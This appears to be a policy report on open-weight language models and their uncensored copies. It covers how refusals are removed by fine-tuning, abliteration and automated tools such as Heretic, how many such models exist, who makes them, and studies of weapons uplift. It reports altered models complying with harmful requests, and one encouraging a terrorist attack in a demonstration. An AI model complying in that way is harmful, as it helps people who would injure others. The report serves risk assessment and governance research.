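# Can Norms Against AI Help with Weapons Reach Open-Weight Models and Their Uncensored Versions?

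## What changes when a model's weights are published?

A large language model is a program that answers or continues text. Nearly everything it can do depends on its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the program responds as the developer wants. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights on machines it controls, and the public sends requests through a website or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, posts the weights as files that anyone can download, run and alter. Some companies do both. OpenAI, for example, runs ChatGPT on closed models but published two open-weight models in August 2025.

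People often call such models "open source", which is a little imprecise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, commissioned by the British government and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a seven-step scale of openness, from models that outsiders cannot access to models whose developer releases the weights, code and training data without conditions. Most public releases fall short of full openness because the developer shares the weights but not the training data or training code. For misuse, the step that matters is the one at which the developer releases the weights.

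### Who can see a model's use, change it or withdraw it

After release, a developer that runs its own model can still monitor how customers use it, limit or cut off accounts, improve the safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching public access to a model's capability, lists these powers and adds that a developer loses all of them over any copy that someone has downloaded.

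*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. A few months later it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people now download from one site more than three million times a month. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have posted a corrected file but could not have made anyone switch to it.

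The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. A July 2024 report by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, lists this among the main consequences of open release, along with users' ability to run the model on their own hardware and customise it beyond what its developer intended. An open-weight developer therefore cannot spot a pattern of abuse or, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, trace a particular misuse to its source.

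Users trick closed models into answering requests they should decline, and people have used popular chatbots to plan violence. But because closed models run on the company's own machines, the company may notice the misuse, ban the account and fix the weakness for all users. If someone alters a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, the company can't reverse the change.

Open weights also have benefits that any restraint must take into account. A hospital can run a model without sending patients' records to another company, and speakers of a language that the large developers neglect can adapt a model to it. Outside researchers can examine the model itself for faults. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that open weights distribute power and reduce single points of failure. The weapons-refusal norm, the shared expectation that nobody should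 build, share or run AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, is much narrower than a ban on open release, so a person can support it and still favour open weights in general.

### A refusal is a habit, separate from knowledge

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, by far the largest stage, the model processes trillions of fragments of text and learns most of what it will ever know. In a later, shorter stage, people teach it how to behave. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 story by the US broadcaster NPR, describes "legions of workers" who instruct models when and how to turn down a request. Refusal is a habit the model learns in this later stage, and the model can still answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.

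Companies that run closed models usually add filters, which are separate programs that scan questions and answers. A developer can publish filters alongside open weights, but whoever runs the model can leave them off. That leaves the model's habit of refusing, which is in the weights themselves and which people try to remove when they "uncensor" a model. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of who makes and distributes such models, defines the practice as the deliberate removal of refusal behaviour from the weights.

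Anyone who has a model's weights can change its habit of refusing, but according to Casper and colleagues, its knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change once absorbed. Removing refusals teaches a model nothing about weapons, so a weak model remains weak, and how much the removal matters depends on what the model had already learned. The developer is the one party with a good opportunity to limit that learning, because it chooses the pretraining data, which it has to do before release. Casper and colleagues report that filtering whole scientific domains out of the data has produced more durable safeguards than filtering aimed at behaviour such as refusal, though they also cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering did not work.

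### How people alter models and pass them on

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on selected data. Most fine-tuning has legitimate purposes, such as teaching a model to draft in a law firm's house style, but it can also weaken or remove refusals, sometimes unintentionally. Abliteration means altering a model's weights directly so that it stops refusing. Either method can produce an uncensored model, a copy that refuses little or nothing. NTIA notes that customising a model typically takes much less skill, money and computing power than training one from scratch. A single person can therefore do work that once required a laboratory.

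Full-size weights are often too large for a home computer. A compressed copy stores each value with less precision, which makes the file smaller and easier to run but usually lowers the model's quality somewhat.

A model hub is a website where people upload and download models. The largest, Hugging Face, hosted about 2.9 million model repositories (pages containing a model's files) in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing which model descends from which. The hub relies on uploaders to state which model theirs came from, and nobody verifies what they enter. An earlier count cited in the paper found that more than 60 per cent of models on the hub had no documented parent. Somebody trying to establish whose model an uncensored copy came from may therefore have to work it out from the weights.

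A hosted service is a company that runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it. Most offer ordinary models, but a few offer altered ones. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a start-up that offers open-weight models without their guardrails, through a browser or a programming interface. Its co-founder argues that people who defend computer systems need to reproduce what attackers do. At the time of the article, the company let customers set up their own moderation and was working on ways to prevent violence, but it did not yet have robust identity checks.

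### From developer to user

The survey by 10a Labs documents one case from a model's release to its use in other software. Mistral AI, a French developer, published the weights of a mid-sized model, Mistral-Small-24B. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to some 144 models, then commissioned the creator of Dolphin, a well-known family of uncensored models, to make a version with the refusals trained away. Venice's own figure for that version's refusal rate is 2.2 per cent. Other accounts on Hugging Face, which also repackage hobbyists' models, published 73 further versions, mostly compressed. On GitHub, where programmers share code, 10a Labs found 77 projects that use either the model or Venice's service. They range from coding assistants to at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot that its sellers marketed to criminals.

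| Link | What it does | In this case | What it can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and publishes the weights | Mistral AI | Its own future releases |
| Producer | Removes the refusals and publishes the result | Dolphin's creator | Its own uploads |
| Redistributor | Repackages other people's models, usually for home computers | Accounts behind the 73 versions | Its own copies |
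| Host | Stores files for download (a hub) or runs the model for customers (a hosted service) | Hugging Face; Venice.ai | Downloads from its site; its customers' access |
| User | Runs the model or sends it requests | Private persons and the builders of the 77 projects | Their own use |

Mistral lost technical control of the model once somebody else downloaded the file. Nothing done with the file after that required Mistral's consent or knowledge. The company could still choose what to publish next, exercise any rights its licence reserved, and speak publicly. It had given up even more control with an earlier model, Mixtral 8x7B, which it released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single website could withdraw it.

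The chain of five links is a simplification. Files usually cross a hub several times, because the developer uploads there, the producer downloads from it and uploads again, and the redistributor does the same. A hub's decisions can therefore affect every link before the last, except where people share files privately. A hosted service has much of the power that the developer lost, since its operator can read requests (if it keeps them), change the model and close accounts. The operator may not want to use that power, particularly if it is selling the model's lack of refusals.

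Someone who runs a small compressed model on a laptop needs no account and leaves no log with anyone else. Large models are harder to hide. NTIA observed that they are more likely to need commercial data centres, whose operators can be targeted with takedown requests and other legal tools.

### Norms, rules and laws

Three kinds of restraint can act on the people in this chain, and discussions of open-weight models tend not to distinguish them. A norm is what people expect of each other, whether or not it is written down, and the penalty for breaking it is disapproval, lost standing or exclusion. A rule is what a particular site or licence forbids, and the site's owner or the licensor enforces it by deleting a model, closing an account or withdrawing permission. A law is made by a state, which enforces it through courts and penalties.

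Suppose someone uploads a model and advertises it as help for making weapons. Other hobbyists might shun the uploader, the hub might delete the page, and a prosecutor might bring a charge. Shunning works only if the uploader cares what the others think, so it is uncertain whether stigma can work on people nobody can identify. Deletion depends on the hub checking for such pages, and a charge requires a statute that covers the act and a person the police can find.

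A hub's written rules can also differ from what happens in practice. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, says the hub states that it removes models that breach its policies, but also reports that users have uploaded models capable of generating non-consensual sexual material.

A licence looks like the developer's best chance of passing a rule on to later users and distributors of a model. The licence for Google's Gemma models lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the agreement. But *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4 per cent of the top 500 models carried permissive open-source licences, which by design do not restrict what people use the model for. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), however, found that open licences were losing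 share of downloads to licences with acceptable-use policies. Both findings may well be right, because the first is a count of models at one time and the second is a trend in downloads up to 2025.

Licence restrictions, where they exist, tend to disappear as models are adapted and reused. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that licences become more permissive as one model is derived from another, even where this might breach the original terms. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed models into the software that people build with them, and found that 35.5 per cent of those steps dropped the restrictive clauses in favour of a more permissive licence. In NTIA's view, use restrictions can be hard to enforce in any case. People who use an adapted model, or software built on one, may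 never have seen the clause that forbids weapons work. The criminal law on making such weapons still applies to them, and a norm may too, since people can know about it without having read any licence.

Mistral AI, Hugging Face and Venice.ai have public names, employees and customers, so they have something to lose by breaking a norm. Many producers and redistributors go by account names, though their pages and followers are public. Someone with a copy of the weights on a laptop has no audience that could disapprove. It is also unclear what the norm requires of producers, because a producer may disapprove of weapons work and still publish a model for fiction or security research that refuses nothing, including questions about weapons. Which of these companies and people can the weapons-refusal norm still reach, and can it change what they do?

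## How many uncensored models are there, and who makes them?

Nobody keeps a register of uncensored models, so researchers estimate their number by searching Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" in uploaders' descriptions of their models and sorting the results. Three studies with data from 2025 and 2026 found 8,608, 11,598 and 12,360 repositories. The counts differ mainly because the studies include different kinds of repositories. Excluding compressed copies, each study's data suggest roughly three or four thousand distinct models.

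### Why the counts differ

The largest and most recent count comes from 10a Labs and covers repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. 10a Labs searched for 55 terms, some of them Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything that 15 prolific accounts had published, for a total of 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted these into types and rejected 30.3 per cent as false matches. That left 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges (blends of several models' weights) and 178 sets of training data. No person checked the sorting, and 10a Labs did not measure how often GPT-5 made mistakes.

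Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, ran a similar search up to September 2025 and kept 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. A filter removed image generators, speech models and the like, but did not check whether each remaining model had lost its refusals. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, instead used family relations between models to infer which were uncensored. A model with an uninformative page is probably uncensored if its parent is, or if its maker trained it on data known to contain harmful answers. The team mapped 17,104 models and their training data, trained a classifier on 2,436 models they had already labeled, and identified 11,598 as uncensored.

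Compressed copies make up 74.5 per cent of the models that Lin and colleagues identified, leaving about 2,950 others. Just over half of Sokhansanj's repositories hold files in a format designed for home computers, which leaves about 4,000. The 10a Labs data also include about 4,000 originals and merges. The three datasets end at different dates, so these counts agree less closely than they appear to, but they suggest that the totals above 8,000 mostly reflect repackaging.

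Search terms cause errors too. Sokhansanj's included "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed" alongside more obvious words, but a model built for role-play may still refuse harmful requests. Plain keyword matching classified only 74 per cent of Lin and colleagues' labelled models correctly, against nearly 99 per cent for their own method. Those labels came largely from the makers' descriptions of their models, so the higher figure mostly measures agreement with the makers' claims. The team also questioned a sample of 84 models that the classifier had marked as uncensored, and judged that all of them were.

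Third, the sources define "uncensored" differently. Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had them. The most downloaded model on their list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral AI itself published without moderation. 10a Labs counts a model only if someone deliberately altered its safety behaviour, which is closer to what most people mean by the word.

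All three studies can also miss models. They cover Hugging Face and rely on what uploaders disclose there. 10a Labs says it did not search private collections, direct downloads, or the Chinese sites ModelScope and Gitee. The true number could be higher or lower than any published figure.

Newer figures are cruder. In May 2026 the NPR story carried by WXXI News put the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. The story separately cites NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, for the finding that abliterated models on the hub now outnumber those altered by other methods. In September NCITE (2026) gave its own figure of "more than 5,000", up from none in 2023. Neither source explains its method, so the later number may be smaller because of different search terms or rounding. Both numbers exceed the 3,471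 originals that 10a Labs found across all methods, so they probably include compressed copies.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote Heretic, a program that automates abliteration. In a Financial Times report, reprinted by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, he claimed that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. He has an obvious interest in reporting a large number, and his total probably includes repackaged copies as well as originals. The 10a Labs data imply about 800 originals made with Heretic by early March 2026, and two or three more months at the same pace would not bring that near 3,500.

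| Source of the count | Data up to | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | All methods, compressed copies, and models that never had safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Text models whose pages match the search terms, with compressed copies |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges, 178 data sets |
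| WXXI News (NPR) | May 2026 | over 6,000 | Abliterated models, probably with copies |
| Weidmann, in The Irish Times | May 2026 | over 3,500 | Models made with Heretic, probably with copies |
| NCITE | September 2026 | more than 5,000 | Abliterated models, probably with copies |

Even the largest of these totals is under half of one per cent of the roughly 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face.

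### How much less they refuse

Two of the studies tested whether the models live up to the label. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and 5 unaltered ones. The requests covered matters such as fraud, election disinformation and breaches of European and Chinese rules, and were new, in case the makers had trained their models on the standard test questions. The altered models complied with 80.0 per cent on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2 per cent. GPT-5 did the judging, and on a sample of 300 answers it agreed with the author 99.7 per cent of the time on whether the model had complied. (10a Labs quotes 74.1 per cent for the altered models, from a preprint of the same study.)

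Lin and colleagues asked 55 harmful questions in 11 categories and found a smaller gap, 69.3 per cent against 23.1. The scoring may explain part of the difference. They counted any answer containing one of 227 stock refusal phrases as a refusal, even if the model apologised and then answered in full. The rates also varied by subject, with the uncensored models answering 89 per cent of the questions about malware but only 40 per cent of those about adult content.

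Both results show that "uncensored" is a matter of degree. Many altered models still decline some requests, and an unaltered DeepSeek model that Sokhansanj tested complied with 39 per cent of the unsafe ones. Neither study reports separate results for weapons of mass destruction, and both mainly measured whether a model answered, rather than whether its answer was correct.

### Growth before and after automated tools

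The number of new uncensored models was rising well before anyone automated the process of making them. Lin and colleagues found 42, including copies, in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. By the summer of 2025 the growth appeared to be slowing, which Sokhansanj linked to a shortage of notable new models to alter.

Heretic, a tool that automates most of the work of removing a model's refusals, came out late that year. Until then, according to 10a Labs, a person needed a working knowledge of how a model operates internally to remove them. Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

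Heretic probably explains most of that jump, but not all of it. In early 2026 it accounted for 54 per cent of new originals. Producers made the other 155 or so a month with different methods, or with methods they did not name, and that is still well above the earlier average of 89. However, that average covers nearly two years of growth, so it understates the pace just before Heretic appeared. Heretic's share could also be higher than 54 per cent, because the pages for about a fifth of all originals don't show how the models were altered.

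Heretic also seems to keep people involved. Slightly under half of its users published only one model, compared with 69 to 75 per cent of people who used fine-tuning. Noam Schwartz, the head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the work once required a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory and that anyone can now do it on a laptop costing about 400 dollars. Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had uncensored Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. A norm among producers now has to reach hundreds of newcomers who needed no training from older members of the community and may never have spoken to one.

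The number of applications rose on a different schedule. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, before Heretic existed. 10a Labs attributes the increase to Ollama, a program and online library that make it easy to run a model on one's own computer. Ollama appears in the documentation of 43 per cent of the projects, while 14 per cent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Thirty per cent use the Dolphin family of models, largely because Ollama offers it by default. Programmers apparently choose whichever of the thousands of uncensored models is easiest to install.

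### Chinese and Western originals

Over the whole period 10a Labs studied, 57 per cent of the uncensored repositories descended from Western models and 38 per cent from Chinese ones. Most of the rest were of unknown origin. Meta's Llama accounted for about half of the Western share, and Alibaba's Qwen for 80 per cent of the Chinese share. The proportion of new uncensored repositories descended from Chinese models rose from 1 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43 and 51 per cent.

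Sokhansanj found the same shift in Qwen's share of uncensored models, which rose from 16.6 per cent before March 2025 to 32.1 per cent afterwards. Sokhansanj suggests that producers like Qwen because it handles many languages and comes with thorough instructions for fine-tuning. 10a Labs suggests more simply that producers alter whatever is popular and available. One prolific producer takes 61 per cent of its source models from Chinese families, another takes 83 per cent from Western ones, and the main redistributors repackage both without distinction. The 10a Labs explanation fits these differences better, because if Qwen's particular strengths were what attracted producers, more of the large ones would probably favour it.

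Either way, pressure on American companies alone would leave about half of the new supply unaffected. Producers also favour small models. In the 10a Labs data, 41 per cent of repositories contain models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (weights), small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

### Many producers, few redistributors

Altering models and repackaging them are mostly the work of different people. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24 per cent of the producers did both. Production is widely spread, but uneven: 61 per cent of producers published just one model, while 22 accounts made 31 per cent of the originals.

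Redistribution is far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52 per cent of the 8,164 compressed copies. Two of the three present themselves as the same team, which would mean one group made about 40 per cent. That team takes public requests on a page with roughly 3,000 discussions, and much of its process is automatic. One of its two accounts has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, so uncensored ones are incidental to its work. Redistributors convert models that are already public, and 10a Labs saw no sign that they coordinate with producers.

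Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, but one producer skews that figure. Its 192 models have about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9.

Sokhansanj found that downloads were even more concentrated, with five accounts receiving 60.6 per cent of all recorded downloads and twenty receiving 85.8 per cent. Judging by their names, most of these accounts belong to individuals or small teams. A few companies take part as well, and Lin and colleagues mention firms that have uploaded whole series of models for offensive cybersecurity, meaning the techniques that attackers use. So although more than a thousand accounts make uncensored models, most downloads go to a few dozen that have reputations to protect, even if only under online names.

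### What a download count does not show

Sokhansanj's repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single ordinary model, had 38.4 million at the same time. These figures don't show how many people downloaded the models, because Hugging Face counts file transfers and does not publish the number of different users. Someone who runs a model on a rented machine, for example, may download it again each time a new machine starts.

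Other effects make the download count too low. A company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and people can share files outside Hugging Face. Hugging Face also hides or does not track downloads for some repositories, and Sokhansanj found no figure for 837 of the 8,608. Hosted use of uncensored models may be small, though. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 models on OpenRouter, a large service that sells access to many companies' models.

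Hugging Face's historical download figures are also unreliable. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open-model adoption, describes them as prone to large, unexplained swings. Its researchers obtained better data directly from Hugging Face for six leading developers, including Meta and Mistral AI. Nobody has published a similar correction for the hobbyist accounts that produce most uncensored models.

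A few models can also account for much of a download total. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model, yet only about 8 per cent of the models had more than 10,000. The ten most downloaded account for nearly half of the downloads in their data, and most of those ten are unmodified releases from developers such as Mistral AI.

The share of downloads that are compressed copies is also unclear. Under Sokhansanj's labels, compressed models account for 10.1 per cent of downloads, but 21.5 per cent of all downloads came from a single account that 10a Labs identifies as the largest redistributor of compressed copies. Many copies must therefore lack the label, and the real share is probably much higher than 10.1 per cent.

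### What people want them for

Most of the evidence about what uncensored models are for comes from their makers' descriptions. Lin and colleagues sorted these descriptions into ten overlapping categories. The most common was general uncensored content (5,056 of the 11,598 models), followed by sexual role-play (3,446), other sexual content (2,411) and explicit stories (2,369). Unrestricted coding applied to 807 models and offensive cybersecurity to 413. No category covers chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The categories came from uploaders' own labels, so one for such weapons would probably have emerged if many makers had advertised help with them.

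Applications have a similar range of uses, but in different proportions. Of 52 websites that Lin and colleagues found running on uncensored models, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered hacking help or malicious code. The role-play count is inflated because the researchers drew partly on two directories of sexual chatbots. On GitHub, 10a Labs classed 37 per cent of the projects as general chatbots, 16 per cent as cybersecurity tools and 16 per cent as tools for processing documents. Sexual role-play and storytelling made up about 6 per cent.

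10a Labs also classed 411 of the 1,643 projects, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious. That figure depends heavily on the definition, which covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". Only nine of the projects are dedicated malware generators. The other 75 per cent were classed as "ambiguous", and none as harmless. Lin and colleagues, who examined 229 GitHub projects by hand, judged that most had benign purposes and flagged only 14, all for sexual role-play or stories. Most of the 10a Labs projects also seem to have attracted little interest, with an average of about seven stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks).

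Criminals use these models. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 about uncensored models, mostly for sexual role-play, malicious code and hacking. In some, experienced users taught others how to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. Uncensored models also have legitimate users, including security researchers. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR that police might use such models to simulate terrorist attacks.

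There is very little evidence of interest in weapons. WXXI News reports one case from the non-profit Counter Extremism Project, in which somebody in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research how much explosive it would take to destroy a building in the United States. This was an unconfirmed boast about conventional explosives. When NCITE demonstrated altered models to members of Congress and their staff in September 2026, a model described step by step how to plan a terrorist attack and encouraged the person asking to go ahead. The demonstration shows how such a model can respond, but it doesn't measure how often people ask for this kind of help.

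The best record of real cases is a tracker kept by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on AI and terrorism in a West Point journal, cites the tracker's list of more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, with links to more than 70 deaths, but does not report how many involved altered models. The article adds that arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier, so they would not yet show a recent rise in the use of uncensored models. People who publish role-play models or hacking tools want others to find them, whereas someone planning a chemical attack with a model on a laptop has good reason to hide. The surveys would probably miss that person even if they counted every model correctly.

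## How much does losing its refusals make a model useful for weapons?

The surveys of uncensored models measured how often the models answer. For an answer to help someone towards a weapon, the model must also know enough to get it right, and the person must be able to act on it. Researchers call this help uplift, meaning how much closer a model brings someone to a harmful goal than ordinary sources would. A model that never refuses gives no uplift if its answers are wrong or repeat what a search engine would have found.

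### Altered models and weapons questions

Tech Against Terrorism, the London non-profit that keeps the tracker of AI-assisted plots, has also tested how models respond to people planning attacks. In a pilot reported in *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), it put single questions to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Two were open-weight models that other people had abliterated. One complied with 89 per cent of the requests and the other with all of them.

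The 27 models together refused outright 57 per cent of the time, and in another 15 per cent of cases they opened with a refusal and then answered. If each model received a similar number of questions, the 25 unaltered ones refused about 61 per cent outright. Abliteration therefore made a large difference, but models with their refusals intact also answered many of the same questions. Two unaltered models from Mistral AI ranked at the bottom of the table with the abliterated pair.

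The organisation judged that about a third of all answers gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. To make this comparison, the testers ran equivalent searches automatically, collected what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded the difference. The altered models supplied only about 7 per cent of the answers, so even if all of theirs earned this grade, more than a quarter of the other models' answers must have earned it too. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public sources, and nine gave material that the organisation considered accurate enough to act on. This category includes conventional explosives, and the organisation's example of actionable material is about them, so neither number measures how many models would help with a weapon of mass destruction.

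One answer out of the roughly ninety each model gave was enough to put it among the 15. The pilot covered 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse, in English, with no follow-up questions and no second attempt after a refusal. Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures a floor for these reasons. That is fair for compliance, since a persistent user would get more answers, but less clear for usefulness, because the organisation wrote the questions, designed the search comparison and graded the answers itself. Its director, Adam Hadley, runs the benchmark and publicly urges developers to adopt this kind of testing. The 89 and 100 per cent figures measure only whether the altered models complied, not how good their answers were.

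### What the refusals were holding back

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI ran a test that separates willingness from ability more clearly. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars for computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They trained away the model's refusals, then trained it further, with web access, to be as capable as possible in biology. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability.

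One of Wallace and colleagues' tests consists of long written questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered copy scored above the human expert benchmark of about 20 per cent. They attribute most of the improvement in biology to the lost refusals and the browsing tool, so the refusals had hidden considerable ability on this test.

Losing refusals mattered much less on other tests. Most of the other biology tests use harmless questions in place of dangerous ones, and the released model already answered the harmless ones. The altered copy was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. The released model never refused the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals made no difference there, and extra training produced at most a slight gain.

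OpenAI assessed the altered copy of gpt-oss against a threshold it calls "High". A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level. The altered model scored lower than o3 on every in-house biology test except one, where it scored a point higher, and about the same as o3 on outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the altered model did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

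Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that on most biology tests, one of them already scored at or near the same level. They did not give the other models the same extra training, so the true difference was probably smaller. However, OpenAI was testing its own product before deciding whether to release it, and it used simple tools and a fairly small set of specialist training data. The team acknowledges that a determined attacker might have got more out of the model.

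### From answers to laboratory work

Written tests can't show whether a beginner could do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial to test this, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together model one way of producing a virus. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the three core tasks (6.6 per cent), as did four of the 77 who also had AI (5.2 per cent).

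So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they saw, they had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They then pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or even reduced success, but a very large average effect is unlikely. Participants with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, a larger share of participants with AI than without it reached the step.

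The chatbots often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot. Only one task had enough successes for the team to compare heavier and lighter users of AI, and the heavier users did no better. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners, unlike trained people, may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

The trial is only indirect evidence about uncensored models, because it compared AI with no AI rather than an altered model with one that refuses. The companies' filters were off, but Hong and colleagues mention no change to the models' own trained refusals. Participants worked in an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, so the result overstates how well a real attempt would go. But models have improved since the summer of 2025, and the team warns against treating its result as a worst case.

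The benefit is much larger in tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The models working alone often did better than the novices they were assisting, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Despite the safeguards, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. An uncensored model would probably have added little for them, because refusals were hardly an obstacle.

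Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports a more worrying result from internal studies at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have access to a model. This need not contradict Hong and colleagues, since four people in their AI group also succeeded. But five people without AI succeeded too, so a comparison group is needed to judge whether the model helped.

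### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Hong and colleagues' participants used closed models. The danger from an uncensored copy depends on how capable the original open-weight model is, and open-weight models have been improving quickly.

In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a test of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released the month before. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model from December 2025, which puts it about six months behind. CAISI's science results, which have nothing to do with weapons, show a small gap:

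| Model | Weights | Olympiad-level science problems, % correct | Graduate-level science questions, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 74.5 | 91.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 73.5 | 90.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 79.5 | 90.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 79.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 83.0 | 92.9 |

The margins of error are about two or three points, so GLM-5.2's score on the graduate-level questions is indistinguishable from those of two of the three closed models. Differences between models are also hard to measure when scores are above 90 per cent.

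In CAISI's biology test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. The test measured willingness to answer, and CAISI did not score whether the answers were correct. It also did not test altered copies, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

Other evidence suggests that open-weight models start with weak refusals. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compared 52 models. The most cautious model refused almost all the dangerous biology questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Removing the refusals from a model like that takes away a safeguard that already failed on most of these questions.

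Tests of a closed model give some idea of what could be at stake once open-weight models catch up. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI provided both the ordinary version of its new model and one without learned refusals. The model outscored every human expert on each of four knowledge tests. On one practical task relevant to biosecurity, the ordinary version refused and the version without refusals set a record, although SecureBio thought a real attacker would find its approach inconvenient. AISI likewise found that leading models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and solving laboratory problems.

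Using outside data, AISI estimates that open models lag by four to eight months overall, and says the gap has narrowed over two years. Its own measurements concern hacking, where it found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of a newer Chinese open-weight model, also focused on hacking. The lag in biology or chemistry could be longer or shorter, particularly as some developers filter dangerous material out of their training data.

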